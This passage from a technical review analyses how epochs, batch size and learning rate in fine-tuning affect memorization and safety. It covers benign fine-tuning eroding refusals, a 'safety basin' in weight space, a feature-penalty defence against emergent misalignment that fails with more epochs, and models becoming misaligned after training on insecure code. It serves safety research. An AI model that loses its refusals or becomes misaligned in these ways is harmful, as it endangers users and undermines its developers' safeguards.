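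A researcher can isolate the effect of repetition by keeping the number of steps fixed. At a batch size of 16, four epochs on 1,000 examples and one epoch on 4,000 examples both take about 250 steps. If both runs use the same learning-rate schedule, their learning rates also add up to almost the same total, so the runs differ mainly in how often they repeat each example.

### What happens when examples repeat

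During the first epoch, every example is new to the model, so a step that lowers the loss on the current batch tends to lower it on unseen examples of the same kind. From the second epoch on, the model is training on examples it has already seen, and the steps also fit details of those examples that don't carry over to others. The loss on the training examples can then keep falling while the loss on held-out examples rises.

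Gradients also shrink as the model fits the data. If the model gives the target token a probability of p, the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for that token is p − 1. As training raises p from 0.5 to 0.99, the size of this derivative falls fifty-fold, from 0.5 to 0.01, and the gradients of the weights shrink with it.

In a short run, large early gradients stay in Adam's running average of squared gradients and keep the steps of later epochs small. In a run of several thousand steps, that average has time to fall and the steps can grow again, but they partly cancel from one batch to the next. This is because the model tends to learn first what the examples have in common, which leaves gradients that reflect individual examples. The sum of the learning rates therefore tends to overstate how far the later epochs move the model.

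In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly models memorize their training data. They trained base models, with no earlier instruction tuning, on long step-by-step solutions at a batch size of one. Each run in the table took 51,200 steps on the same learning-rate schedule, so only the balance between epochs and examples varied. The memorization column gives the share of tokens in the training answers that the model ranked as most probable. Benchmark accuracy is the average over two mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions.

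| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B, memorization | Olmo3-7B, benchmark accuracy | Qwen3-4B, benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 84.1% | 27.6% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2% | 36.5% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0% | 38.5% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100.0% | 38.8% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 100.0% | 38.4% | 12.4% |

Memorization depended mainly on the number of epochs rather than the number of steps. After 16 epochs it was nearly complete whether the dataset had 200 examples or 3,200, although the larger dataset took sixteen times as many steps. But these runs used a batch size of one, so each example got its own step in every epoch. At a batch size of 128, 16 epochs on 400 examples would take 64 steps, and the model would probably memorize much less at the same learning rate.

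### Repeated passes against fresh data

A theoretical result for a much simpler model suggests that the first few repeats are nearly as good as new data. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) studies linear regression trained with plain gradient descent. It calculates how many times larger a dataset would have to be for one pass to match K passes over N examples. This ratio is about K when K is small. As K grows, the ratio levels off at a limit that increases with N, in one case in proportion to log N. In that case, the limit for 10,000 examples would be about twice the limit for 100, so small datasets reach their limit sooner.

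O'Neill and colleagues compared repeated and fresh data by fine-tuning two 8-billion-parameter language models with LoRA on three of their four customer datasets. They kept the batch size and learning rate fixed for each pairing of model and task. Replacing repeated passes over 5,000 examples with half as many passes over 10,000 lowered the loss on held-out examples in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 16%. Both approaches used the same number of steps, so the improvement came from the new examples.

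They also found that going from 10,000 to 15,000 examples lowered the loss in all 18 comparisons, by an average of 5.9%. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of fresh data in the same way, because their runs lasted one, two or four epochs, and no combination of these gives 10,000 and 15,000 examples the same number of steps.

Kopiczko and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their models did far better with fewer examples and more epochs. But held-out loss also rose with repetition in their experiments, even as benchmark accuracy improved, so most of the disagreement is about which measure to trust. Held-out loss rises sharply when a model gives a very low probability to acceptable wording, even if its own answer would be correct.

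The task also matters. Many single-epoch models never finished their reasoning, and an unfinished answer counts as wrong. Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its answers within the 30,000-token limit after one epoch and 89% after 32 epochs. Learning when to stop may need more repetition than learning a customer-support task. The learning rate doesn't explain the result, because Kopiczko and colleagues picked the rate that worked best for one epoch on 51,200 examples. They found no definite cause for the advantage of repetition and call it an open problem.

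Researchers had already found with earlier language models that small datasets could need more than the usual number of epochs. BERT, a 2018 model that people fine-tuned to classify text, often gave very different results when only the random seed changed. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2020) traced this partly to the convention of training for three epochs regardless of dataset size. At the paper's batch size of 32, three epochs on 1,000 examples take only 96 steps. On a 1,000-example version of MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, training for longer raised average accuracy from 52.2% to 67.5% and cut the standard deviation across seeds from 4.2 points to 1.1. Longer training brought no improvement on the full versions of two other datasets, which had several thousand examples.

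Zhang and colleagues identified another cause that had to do with the size of the steps. The usual BERT software left out Adam's correction for its averages starting at zero. At the default settings, this makes a step too long by a factor of

$$\frac{1-0.9^{\,t}}{\sqrt{1-0.999^{\,t}}}$$

where t is the number of the step. The factor is 3.2 at the first step, rises above 6, and is still 3.3 at step 96. Every step of a 96-step run is therefore more than three times its intended length, while in a run of many thousands of steps the error soon becomes negligible. Without the correction, 48% of the runs on one small dataset scored close to random guessing.

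*On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) recommended restoring the correction and training for 20 epochs, until the training loss is almost zero. With 1,000 examples and a batch size of 32, that means 640 steps instead of the 96 in 3 epochs. Like Kopiczko and colleagues' results, this advice implies that near-complete memorization of a small dataset is acceptable, and it concerns only task performance.

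### What eight epochs do to other abilities

O'Neill and colleagues also measured how longer training affects a model's behaviour outside the fine-tuned task. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B for one, two, four or eight epochs on 5,000 examples from each of four tasks, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They also included a smaller Qwen model. Each length was a separate run with its own complete learning-rate schedule. They recorded held-out loss, an automated judge's score for the model's answers on the task, and accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a word limit.

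In every case, held-out loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose steadily up to eight. On the harder tasks it rose by 40% to 120%, and the smaller model overfitted more than the larger ones. Adding data hardly changed the best number of epochs. With 10,000 or 15,000 examples, four epochs always gave a higher loss than the better of one or two epochs.

The judge's scores didn't follow the loss. In the detailed results, they held steady or rose up to eight epochs, though O'Neill and colleagues conclude more cautiously that judged quality does not improve after about two. The scores are weak evidence about behaviour outside the task. The customers' training examples had been revised until they passed the same evaluation, so a model that imitates them more closely should score well on it.

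General instruction-following declined with more epochs in about half the cases. The steepest reported fall was for Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning on customer support, where IFEval accuracy went from 0.73 at two epochs to 0.34 at eight. On information-extraction tasks, IFEval accuracy was already low and stayed about the same. In the larger-data runs, it fell between one and four epochs in ten of twelve cases, by an average of 0.15, although each of those scores came from only 50 prompts. Accuracy fell by similar amounts with LoRA and full fine-tuning.

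By this measure, more epochs do make fine-tuning stronger, even after the model has stopped improving at its task. One further run suggests that repetition is only part of the reason. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on customer support for eight epochs at a constant learning rate and compared it with an eight-epoch run whose rate decayed. The held-out losses were almost the same, at 0.13 and 0.14, but IFEval accuracy was 0.15 with the constant rate and 0.39 with the decaying one.

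The difference could come from the constant schedule's larger sum of learning rates over training or from its larger final steps, but not from the number of epochs. The result comes from a single pair of runs, and O'Neill and colleagues treat it only as an indication.

### Epochs and refusals

The best-known results on epochs and safety come from Qi and colleagues in 2023. In one experiment, they fine-tuned two models on 10 "identity-shifting" examples. These examples weaken refusals without containing openly harmful text. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, each epoch was a single optimizer step. The table gives the harmfulness rate, the share of test requests whose replies received the worst score.

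| | Before training | 3 epochs | 5 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0% | 54.2% | 72.1% | 68.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 7.3% | 49.1% | 87.3% |

For Llama, most of the effect came within three steps. The decline between five and ten epochs was 13 requests out of 330, which could be chance. These runs can't separate the effect of repeating examples from the effect of taking more steps, because every step used the same ten examples.

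GPT-3.5 Turbo was still changing quickly at ten epochs. OpenAI's service chose the batch size, and Qi and colleagues don't report it, so ten epochs could have been 10 steps or 100. The two rows therefore show only that the two training procedures had different effects after the same number of epochs, not that the first few updates changed GPT-3.5 Turbo less than Llama.

More epochs did not have the same effect on harmless data. Qi and colleagues trained both models on Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 general instructions with replies, after removing the safety-related examples.

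| | Before training | 1 epoch | 3 epochs | 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% | 16.7% | 13.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% | 27.3% | 23.0% |

At Llama's batch size of 128, one epoch took about 390 steps and five took nearly 2,000, but the harmfulness rate was slightly lower after five. Qi and colleagues thought that overfitting had probably made the models worse at everything, including answering harmful requests. Under their measure, a reply had to carry out the request fully to get the highest score, so a model that no longer refused but answered badly would count as less harmful. The falling rates are therefore weak evidence that refusals recovered.

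*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak et al., 2025) argues instead that epochs seem to matter little only when the learning rate is high, for example 5×10⁻⁵. Early in training, the weights then leave the region in which the model behaves safely, and attack success stays high however long training continues. Lowering the learning rate reduced attack success from 15.56% to 8.56%, while scores on a test of general helpfulness stayed similar or improved.

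This explanation fits the Llama runs on 10 examples, which used a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵ and reached three quarters of their highest harmfulness rate in three steps. It fits the Alpaca runs less well, because Qi and colleagues trained Llama on Alpaca at 2×10⁻⁵, Kim and colleagues' default rate, and harmfulness still didn't rise with more epochs. The model could have overfitted, as Qi and colleagues suggested, or it may have settled near a solution, after which its weights hardly changed. Measuring the weights or the KL divergence after each epoch would help distinguish these possibilities.

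The learning-rate schedule can also make later epochs weaker. In Kim and colleagues' runs, which lasted between one and ten epochs, the software repeatedly multiplied the learning rate by 0.85. If it did so once per epoch, the learning-rate sum after E epochs, in multiples of the first epoch's, was

$$1 + 0.85 + 0.85^2 + \dots + 0.85^{E-1} = \frac{1-0.85^E}{0.15}$$

Under this schedule, the summed learning rate over ten epochs is 5.4 times that of one epoch, and no number of epochs can raise it above 6.7 times. A flat curve in the later epochs is therefore partly due to the learning rate being too small to move the weights much.

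### A defence that failed with more training

Longer training can also reverse a safety result obtained after one epoch. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) tried to prevent emergent misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It identified 20 internal features that could both cause and suppress misaligned answers, then fine-tuned the model on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice, with a penalty whenever training pushed one of those features in the harmful direction.

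With a batch size of 64, one epoch took about 93 steps. Without the penalty, 40% of the model's answers to unrelated test questions were misaligned after that epoch. A penalty strength of 1,000 reduced this to 21%, and a strength of 100,000 reduced it to 2.8%, although the strongest penalty also made 12% of the answers incoherent.

When training continued for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. At a penalty strength of 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two epochs. The penalty stayed close to zero throughout, so the 20 features had not become active again. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's tests suggest that the model had come to rely on other features in the same layer or earlier ones. Penalizing a larger set of 100 features, including some found in the model after misalignment had returned, kept the misalignment rate consistently lower.

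The experiment shows that a defence that holds for 93 steps may not hold for 186. Whether repeating examples contributed is unclear, because no run of the same length used fresh examples.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu changed the learning rate for these longer runs. Their one-epoch runs began at 7.5×10⁻⁵ and decayed in a straight line to zero, while the longer runs used a constant 3.75×10⁻⁵. They wanted the first epoch to involve roughly the same amount of change in both cases. For a starting rate α₀ and S steps, the learning-rate sum of the decaying run is

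$$\sum_{t=1}^{S}\alpha_0\left(1-\frac{t-1}{S}\right)=\alpha_0\,\frac{S+1}{2}$$

A constant rate of α₀/2 gives α₀S/2, which is almost the same. With 93 steps, the sums are 0.00353 and 0.00349, about 1% apart. A constant rate of 7.5×10⁻⁵ would have doubled the sum.

Stretching the straight-line decay over two epochs would not have matched either. The learning rate would have averaged about three quarters of its starting value during the first epoch instead of half, so the sum of the learning rates over that epoch would have been about 50% larger than in the one-epoch run. With eight epochs, it would have been almost 90% larger. A copy of the model saved after the first epoch of a long run is therefore not equivalent to a model trained for one epoch, unless the researcher has adjusted the schedule.

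A constant rate of α₀/2 gives the same learning-rate sum as the decaying run, but halfway through the epoch the decaying run has already used about three quarters of that sum and the constant run only half. Gradient noise also causes random movement, whose variance grows with the sum of the squared learning rates, which is about α₀²S/3 for the decaying run and α₀²S/4 for the constant one. The typical random movement is therefore about 15% larger with decay. A constant rate of 0.58α₀ would match that movement but would make the learning-rate sum too large.

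The last steps also differ in size. The decaying run ends with a learning rate near zero, while the constant run's stays at half the original peak. Ustaomeroglu and Qu call the match rough and say that none of their conclusions depend on comparing the first epochs of the two kinds of run.

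## Does a smaller batch erode safety more?

In most published comparisons, fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's refusals more when the batch size was smaller. The main exception is a set of runs on 100 examples, in which medium-sized batches did the most harm. Researchers usually kept the learning rate and the number of epochs fixed, so their small-batch runs also took more optimizer steps.

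### One epoch of Alpaca at four batch sizes

Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch on about 50,000 Alpaca examples, at four batch sizes and two learning rates. The table gives each run's harmfulness rate and the approximate number of steps that each batch size implies.

| Batch size | Optimizer steps | Learning rate 2×10⁻⁵ | Learning rate 5×10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,125 | 23.6% | 46.4% |
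| 32 | 1,563 | 20.6% | 37.9% |
| 64 | 782 | 15.8% | 31.5% |
| 128 | 391 | 16.1% | 34.2% |

They thought "larger and unstable gradient updates" might explain why small batches and high learning rates did more harm. Under Adam, however, a smaller batch makes each update noisier without making it much larger. The model also received eight times as many updates at a batch size of 16 as at 128, with no reduction in the learning rate. Either extra updates or noisier updates would produce the pattern in the table, so we can't tell from these runs which one caused it.

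The two columns show that raising the learning rate 2.5-fold roughly doubled the harmfulness rate at every batch size, while cutting the batch size from 128 to 16 multiplied it by only 1.4 to 1.5. According to the movement formula, that cut should move a typical weight between 2.8 and 8 times as far, which is more than the higher learning rate does. If total movement alone decided the outcome, the smaller batch should have increased harmfulness more than the higher learning rate did, but it increased it much less.

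The formula probably overstates movement in runs this long because it assumes that the gradients never change. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* trained Qwen3-8B on 3,000 to 50,000 Alpaca examples for ten epochs at a batch size of 8, which takes 3,750 to 62,500 steps. The weights' movement along one unsafe direction grew only from about 8 to about 12, so nearly 17 times as many steps moved them about 1.5 times as far. A higher learning rate, in contrast, lengthens every step, including the early ones, when the gradients are still large and consistent.

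Chance could also explain some of the differences. Harmfulness was higher at a batch size of 128 than at 64, by one request out of 330 at the lower learning rate and nine at the higher one. Qi and colleagues give a single figure for each setting. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) reports results from five random seeds for the same model, trained on Alpaca for one epoch at a batch size of 128. Attack success averaged 34.6%, with a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points. That standard deviation is larger than the 7.5-point difference between batch sizes of 16 and 128 in the first column of the table, although the two papers used different test requests. The pattern is similar at both learning rates, which makes it less likely that chance explains all of the differences.

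Batch size also distorts Qi and colleagues' comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning. After one epoch of Alpaca, the harmfulness rate was 25.2% with LoRA and 16.1% with full fine-tuning, but the LoRA run used a batch size of 16 and the full fine-tuning run used 128. Full fine-tuning at a batch size of 16 gave 23.6%, so most of the gap disappears when both methods take the same number of steps. The learning rates still differed, at 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 2×10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning.

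### Tuning the settings for safety

Kim and colleagues argued in 2025 that poor training settings cause much of the safety loss that others had attributed to fine-tuning itself. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of about 14,400 instructions and answers written by Databricks employees. With their default settings, attacks succeeded on 83 of 520 harmful requests (15.96%). After they tuned the learning rate, batch size, gradient accumulation and number of epochs, attacks succeeded on 24 (4.62%). The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness scored out of 10, rose from 4.46 to 4.89.

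On Alpaca, tuning reduced attack success from 18.46% to 8.08%, while the MT-Bench score fell from 4.98 to 4.67. The Dolly model's score on a set of complex but harmless prompts also fell, from 80.5 to 74.8. Part of the safety gain may therefore come from the models being less likely to answer difficult prompts of any kind.

Kim and colleagues treat batch size and gradient accumulation as separate settings and find that raising either one reduces attack success. Gradient accumulation is another way to raise the effective batch size, so both results are evidence about the same change.

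Kim and colleagues gave some of these runs extra epochs because their settings slowed learning, and a run could otherwise look safe merely because the model had learned less. They report a range of one to ten epochs but not the number for each run or the best model's settings, so readers can't calculate how many steps that model took.

The default run used 8 examples on each of two GPUs, which makes a batch size of 16 and 900 steps per epoch on Dolly. (The paper also gives the batch size as 8. If that was the total, an epoch took 1,800 steps.) If accumulation over eight passes raised the batch size from 16 to 128, an epoch would take 113 steps, and the run would need eight epochs to match the original 900. But if the software cut the learning rate by 15% after each epoch, the learning rates summed over all steps would be only about 60% of the original total. Extra epochs can therefore restore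 the number of steps without fully restoring how far the weights move.

Kim and colleagues describe their default as the setting that Qi and colleagues used, but Qi and colleagues fine-tuned on Alpaca at a batch size of 128. They measured 5.2% attack success on the same 520 requests, also by searching replies for refusal phrases. This is lower than the 8.08% that Kim and colleagues reached on Alpaca after tuning, so some of the improvement may come from correcting an unusually small batch size. But He and colleagues also used a batch size of 128 on Alpaca and measured 43.6% on these requests, so comparisons between papers are unreliable.

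### The safety basin

Kim and colleagues believe that small batches and high learning rates pull a model out of its "safety basin". *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) introduced this term for a region around the original weights in which a model keeps refusing harmful requests. To map the region, researchers choose two random directions in weight space, move the weights various distances along them, and test the model at each point. *AsFT* (2025) writes the result as

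$$f(\alpha, \beta) = S(\theta + \alpha \hat d_1 + \beta \hat d_2)$$

θ stands for the original weights, d̂₁ and d̂₂ are the two directions, scaled to length one, and α and β are the distances along them. S is a measure of unsafe behaviour, usually the attack success rate. The basin is the set of points, within chosen limits on α and β, where S is at or below a threshold.

*Navigating the Safety Landscape* found a similar shape using two methods of judging replies and two sets of harmful requests. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), safety is flat inside the basin and collapses abruptly at its edge, whereas fine-tuning usually erodes a model's other abilities gradually. If so, a small increase in movement near the edge could greatly reduce safety.

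Experiments with random noise suggest how large the basin is. When Kim and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.004 to the weights, the model's safety disappeared while its helpfulness declined only slowly. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B's average safety score stayed at 0.9 or above with noise of 0.003. It also derived a minimum level of safety that depends on the distance between the original and fine-tuned weights.

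These figures allow a rough check on whether gradient noise alone could push a model out. The random movement of a weight is at most about the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps. That limit is 0.0028 in Qi and colleagues' noisiest run (3,125 steps at 5×10⁻⁵) and 0.0004 in their default run (391 steps at 2×10⁻⁵). Both are below 0.004, so gradient noise would probably not be enough if it moved the weights as evenly as Gaussian noise does. But gradient noise is uneven. It comes from real examples and may be concentrated in directions to which the model's answers are unusually sensitive.

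The shared gradient also moves the weights in particular directions, and the edge of the basin may be much closer in those directions than in random ones. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* tracked Qwen3-8B through fine-tuning on 5,000 Dolly examples. The safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while the weights moved the first 6 units along an unsafe direction. It then dropped below 1, even though the weights were moving more slowly, which looks like the model leaving a basin. The safety of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined more evenly during fine-tuning on Alpaca, so the edge isn't equally sharp for every model and dataset.

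### A peak on 100 examples

In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried five batch sizes and found that harmfulness tended to peak between 10 and 20. They trained on 100 harmless Dolly examples, chosen using a score that favours large gradients and longer answers. The setup they describe used five epochs and a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵. Their result differs from the basin account, which suggests that harm should keep rising as batches get smaller, because smaller batches take more steps.

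The paper describes some of its other batch sizes as "per device", and the server had two GPUs, so the batch sizes here could be either per GPU or total. The next table shows the number of steps in each case, assuming that the software keeps partial batches.

| Stated batch size | Steps if this is the total | Steps if this is per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 125 |
| 5 | 100 | 50 |
| 10 | 50 | 25 |
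| 20 | 25 | 15 |
| 40 | 15 | 10 |

Harm peaked at 25 to 50 steps, or at 15 to 25 if the stated batch sizes are per GPU. A batch size of 2 did less harm than a batch size of 10 or 20, even though it gave at least five times as many steps and the steps were noisier. So neither more steps nor more noise always makes a model less safe.

Overtraining is one possible reason. At a batch size of 2, the model takes 50 steps in each pass over the same 100 examples, so it may memorize them and become worse at answering anything else. Guan and colleagues used Qi and colleagues' judging scale, which makes a model that answers badly look safer than it is, even if it no longer refuses. Scoring refusals and answer quality separately would test this explanation.

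Another experiment by Guan and colleagues supports it indirectly. They mixed a small share of the selected examples, as little as 1%, into a dataset of 2,000 Dolly examples and trained for one epoch at a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵. Smaller batches did substantially more harm, as in Qi and colleagues' Alpaca runs, which also lasted one epoch. The peak appeared only when the model was trained on the same few examples five times, although those runs also used a different learning rate and different data.

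He and colleagues also found that smaller batches tended to do more harm when they compared batch sizes of 10, 20 and 50 on 100 selected mathematics problems. With their default of five epochs, those runs would take 50, 25 and 10 steps. Guan and colleagues likewise found that harmfulness fell above a batch size of 20. He and colleagues would have needed to test batches smaller than 10 to find a peak.

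Guan and colleagues warn that users with little computing power may face greater safety risks because they have to use small batches. But these users can raise the batch size through gradient accumulation, or lower the learning rate.

### The same training on different data

The choice of examples can matter more than the batch size. Kim and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning with ORCA, a collection of instructions that includes multi-step reasoning tasks. Attack success was 0% after training on 15,000 ORCA examples and 0.19% (one request out of 520) after training on 50,000. Dolly and Alpaca, which are about the same sizes as the two ORCA sets, respectively, led to 15.96% and 18.46%. At a batch size of 16, an epoch takes 938 steps on the smaller ORCA set and 900 on Dolly, so the number of steps can't explain the difference.

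Kim and colleagues measured how closely each dataset resembled a set of safety examples. On a scale where 1 means identical structure, ORCA scored 0.013 and Dolly 0.002. They consider even ORCA's score too low for similarity to be the full explanation. Refusals among ORCA's answers could also have protected the model, since Guan and colleagues found that adding as few as five safety examples consistently reduced harmfulness.

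Experiments by He and colleagues show how much the data can matter in a very short run. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on different sets of 100 Alpaca examples, always for five epochs at a batch size of 20 and a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵, so every run took 25 steps.

| 100 examples from Alpaca | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Gradients least like those of harmful examples | 3.8% |
| Random choice | 13.0% |
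| Random choice, with answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% |
| Internal representations most like those of harmful examples | 71.0% |

Rewriting the answers as lists while keeping the same questions and training settings quadrupled attack success. He et al. suggest that a model trained on lists may begin its reply with the first item instead of a refusal. They also found that the gradients of list examples pointed slightly towards those of harmful examples, while those of random examples pointed slightly away.

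### Steps, noise or distance

The ORCA runs show that the number of steps is not harmful in itself. The size of the steps also matters. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* trained Qwen3-8B for 1,250 steps on the 1,000 Dolly examples it ranked riskiest. Attack success was about 71% at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵ but 13.9% at 10⁻⁵.

Some evidence suggests that unstable updates erode safety. Kim and colleagues tried gradient clipping, which scales down unusually large gradients without changing the number of steps. Attack success on Dolly fell from 15.96% to 9.62%. However, clipping can also change how far the weights move, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

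There is stronger evidence that distance from the original weights matters. Across Kim and colleagues' fine-tuned models, larger weight changes correlated with higher attack success. Kim and colleagues also blended the original weights back into a fine-tuned model, which lowered attack success while helpfulness stayed fairly steady. Blending happens after training, so it shortens the distance without changing the steps or the noise that produced it. But penalizing large weight changes during training barely helped. It reduced attack success from 15.96% to 14.42% on Dolly and made no difference on Alpaca.

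Together with He and colleagues' results, this suggests that safety depends mainly on how far the weights move in certain harmful directions. A smaller batch would then erode safety more mostly because training takes more steps at the same learning rate. The evidence for this explanation of the batch-size effect is indirect, because none of these studies measured movement in those directions at different batch sizes.

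An experiment could separate the effect of steps from that of noise by fixing the number of steps and the learning rate and changing only the batch size. On Alpaca, runs with batch sizes of 16 and 128 would both stop after 391 steps. The first would use about 6,250 examples and the second all 50,000, so neither would repeat any. If noise erodes safety, the small-batch model should still refuse less. If movement along the shared gradient erodes it, the large-batch model should be at least as harmful, because less noise lets Adam move the weights up to 2.8 times as far in each step.

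The large-batch model would also train on more varied examples. To test whether this matters, a third run could use a batch size of 128 on only the 6,250 examples, although it would have to repeat each one about eight times.

Researchers could test whether distance explains the difference between batch sizes by saving each model at regular intervals and plotting attack success against two measures of distance, weight change and KL divergence. If the curves for the two batch sizes coincide, distance is enough to explain the difference. If the small-batch curve is higher at the same distance, noise must be moving the model in a less safe direction.

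The experiment would need many repetitions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of Δ at the usual 5% significance level, each batch size needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With He and colleagues' 9.2 points for σ and the 7.5-point difference in Qi and colleagues' table for Δ, that makes 24 runs per batch size.

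None of these studies ran such an experiment. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that researchers usually run safety experiments once, with fixed settings, because of the cost. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) labels its saved models by optimizer step and makes its main comparison at step 300. Its standard setup uses only one batch size, 4, so 300 steps amount to 1.2 passes over its 1,000 examples.

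## Can the step count decide whether a safety finding appears?

The step count can decide whether at least some safety findings appear. Schreiber and Goldstein reported that two of twelve open models became consistently misaligned after 43 optimizer steps on insecure code. Judging by the copies they saved during training, they would have found one such model after 16 steps and none after 8. Tests of defences against harmful fine-tuning also depend on the number of steps, because a defence that works in a short run often fails in a longer one.

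### Two models out of twelve

To measure how common emergent misalignment is, Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned twelve models, with 4 to 671 billion weights, on programming tasks whose sample answers contained security flaws. As a control, they fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on secure code. They repeated nearly all the runs with a second random seed. The fine-tuned models completed each of 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning fully aligned. The researchers counted a model as emergently misaligned if its insecure-code version scored significantly lower than its secure-code version.

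Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B met this standard with both seeds, while three more models met it with one. Schreiber and Goldstein concluded that emergent misalignment is "far from universal" and that it appears consistently only in models with more than 200 billion weights.

They also looked for when each misaligned run went wrong. The final model was misaligned in seven of the 23 combinations of model and seed. In these seven, the last checkpoint at which the insecure-code and secure-code versions did not yet differ significantly came between step 8 and step 36. By then, the models had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task on average, and at least 75% in every case.

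The table shows the results these figures imply for shorter runs, assuming that no model was misaligned at an earlier checkpoint and then recovered.

| Training stopped after | Misaligned runs (of 23) | Models misaligned with both seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 0 | 0 |
| 16 steps | 3 | 1 |
| 28 steps | 4 | 2 |
| 40 steps | 7 | 2 |

New cases were still appearing when training ended. Three of the seven runs became misaligned only after step 28. On a separate test of truthfulness, thirteen combinations of model and seed became significantly worse, and in seven of them the last safe checkpoint was at step 31 or later. In two it was at step 40, so the decline apparently became significant only in the last three steps. Some of these late changes happened in models with 8 or 20 billion weights, which never became misaligned on the main test.

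The 16 runs that stayed aligned are right-censored, meaning we know only that misalignment did not appear within 43 steps. If training had continued, it might have appeared at step 60, or it might never have appeared.

The final scores suggest that longer training would have made some of the other models consistently misaligned, but not all of them. Llama-3.1-70B came very close to being the third such model. It was clearly misaligned with one seed, and with the other it scored 0.99 points worse than the control (p = 0.051). With both seeds, GPT-OSS-20B scored slightly better after fine-tuning on insecure code than on secure code, so nothing suggests that longer training would have made it misaligned.

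"Safe" here means only that the test found no significant difference. Qwen3-30B-Base counted as misaligned with a difference of 1.00 points, while Llama-3.1-70B counted as safe with a difference of 0.99 because its scores were less precise. With more completions per model, some of the last safe checkpoints would probably have come earlier.

### Late in a short run

Schreiber and Goldstein describe emergent misalignment as a product of overtraining that develops late, after a model has nearly mastered its task. But they mean late in a run of 43 steps. Step 36 of that run would fall in the first ninth of the 338-step epoch that a batch size of 16 would give.

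Misalignment could appear at a later step in the longer run. If it depends on how far the weights drift, the movement formula implies that the model would need 1 to 2.8 times as many steps as in the shorter run, depending on how noisy the gradients are. If it depends on how many examples the model has seen, the model would need eight times as many steps.

| What misalignment depends on | Earliest last safe step | Latest last safe step |
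|---|---|---|
| Observed at batch size 128 | 8 | 36 |
| Drift, consistent gradients, batch size 16 | 8 | 36 |
| Drift, noisy gradients, batch size 16 | 23 | 102 |
| Examples seen, batch size 16 | 64 | 288 |

In the last case, changing the batch size would not change the result after one epoch, and the count would still be two of twelve. If drift matters, the smaller batch leaves at least 236 more steps in which other models could become misaligned. Saving checkpoints during a run at a batch size of 16 would help distinguish these cases.

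A stopping point chosen at one batch size therefore shouldn't be reused at another. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping early and show that it avoids misalignment in five of their seven cases while keeping at least 90% of what the model learned. For DeepSeek-V3.1, this meant stopping at step 8, after about 1,000 examples. With a batch size of 16, the same number of examples would take about 63 steps.

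### Smaller steps instead of fewer

In one case in the same paper, the size of the steps changed the result. OpenAI's fine-tuning service returns only the final model, so Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't stop GPT-4o early. They tried to make their own checkpoints by fine-tuning on successive pieces of the dataset, but small pieces had no measurable effect and large ones skipped over the change they were looking for.

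Lowering the learning rate to 3% of the default shrank the gap between the insecure-code and secure-code versions from 2.38 points to 0.56, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the insecure-coding task.

The dataset and presumably the number of steps stayed the same, but the learning-rate sum fell to 3% of its original value. Stopping a 43-step run at the full learning rate after one or two steps would give the same reduction. Since GPT-4o still learned the task, the default setting must have been far stronger than the task required. Schreiber and Goldstein tried only one reduced rate, so the result doesn't show how misalignment varies between the two settings.

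The learning rate may also matter for the twelve open models. Schreiber and Goldstein set each model's rate by a rule of thumb and don't list the values. If the rule gave some models larger steps than others, part of the apparent effect of model size could come from the learning rate.

### How other studies trained their models

Several other 2026 studies found misalignment in much smaller models, and two of them used more steps per epoch. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* covers three models with 7 to 14 billion weights, trained on harmful answers about medicine, finance and sport. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) trained models with 8 to 14 billion weights on bad medical advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained larger models on several datasets, including insecure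 code.

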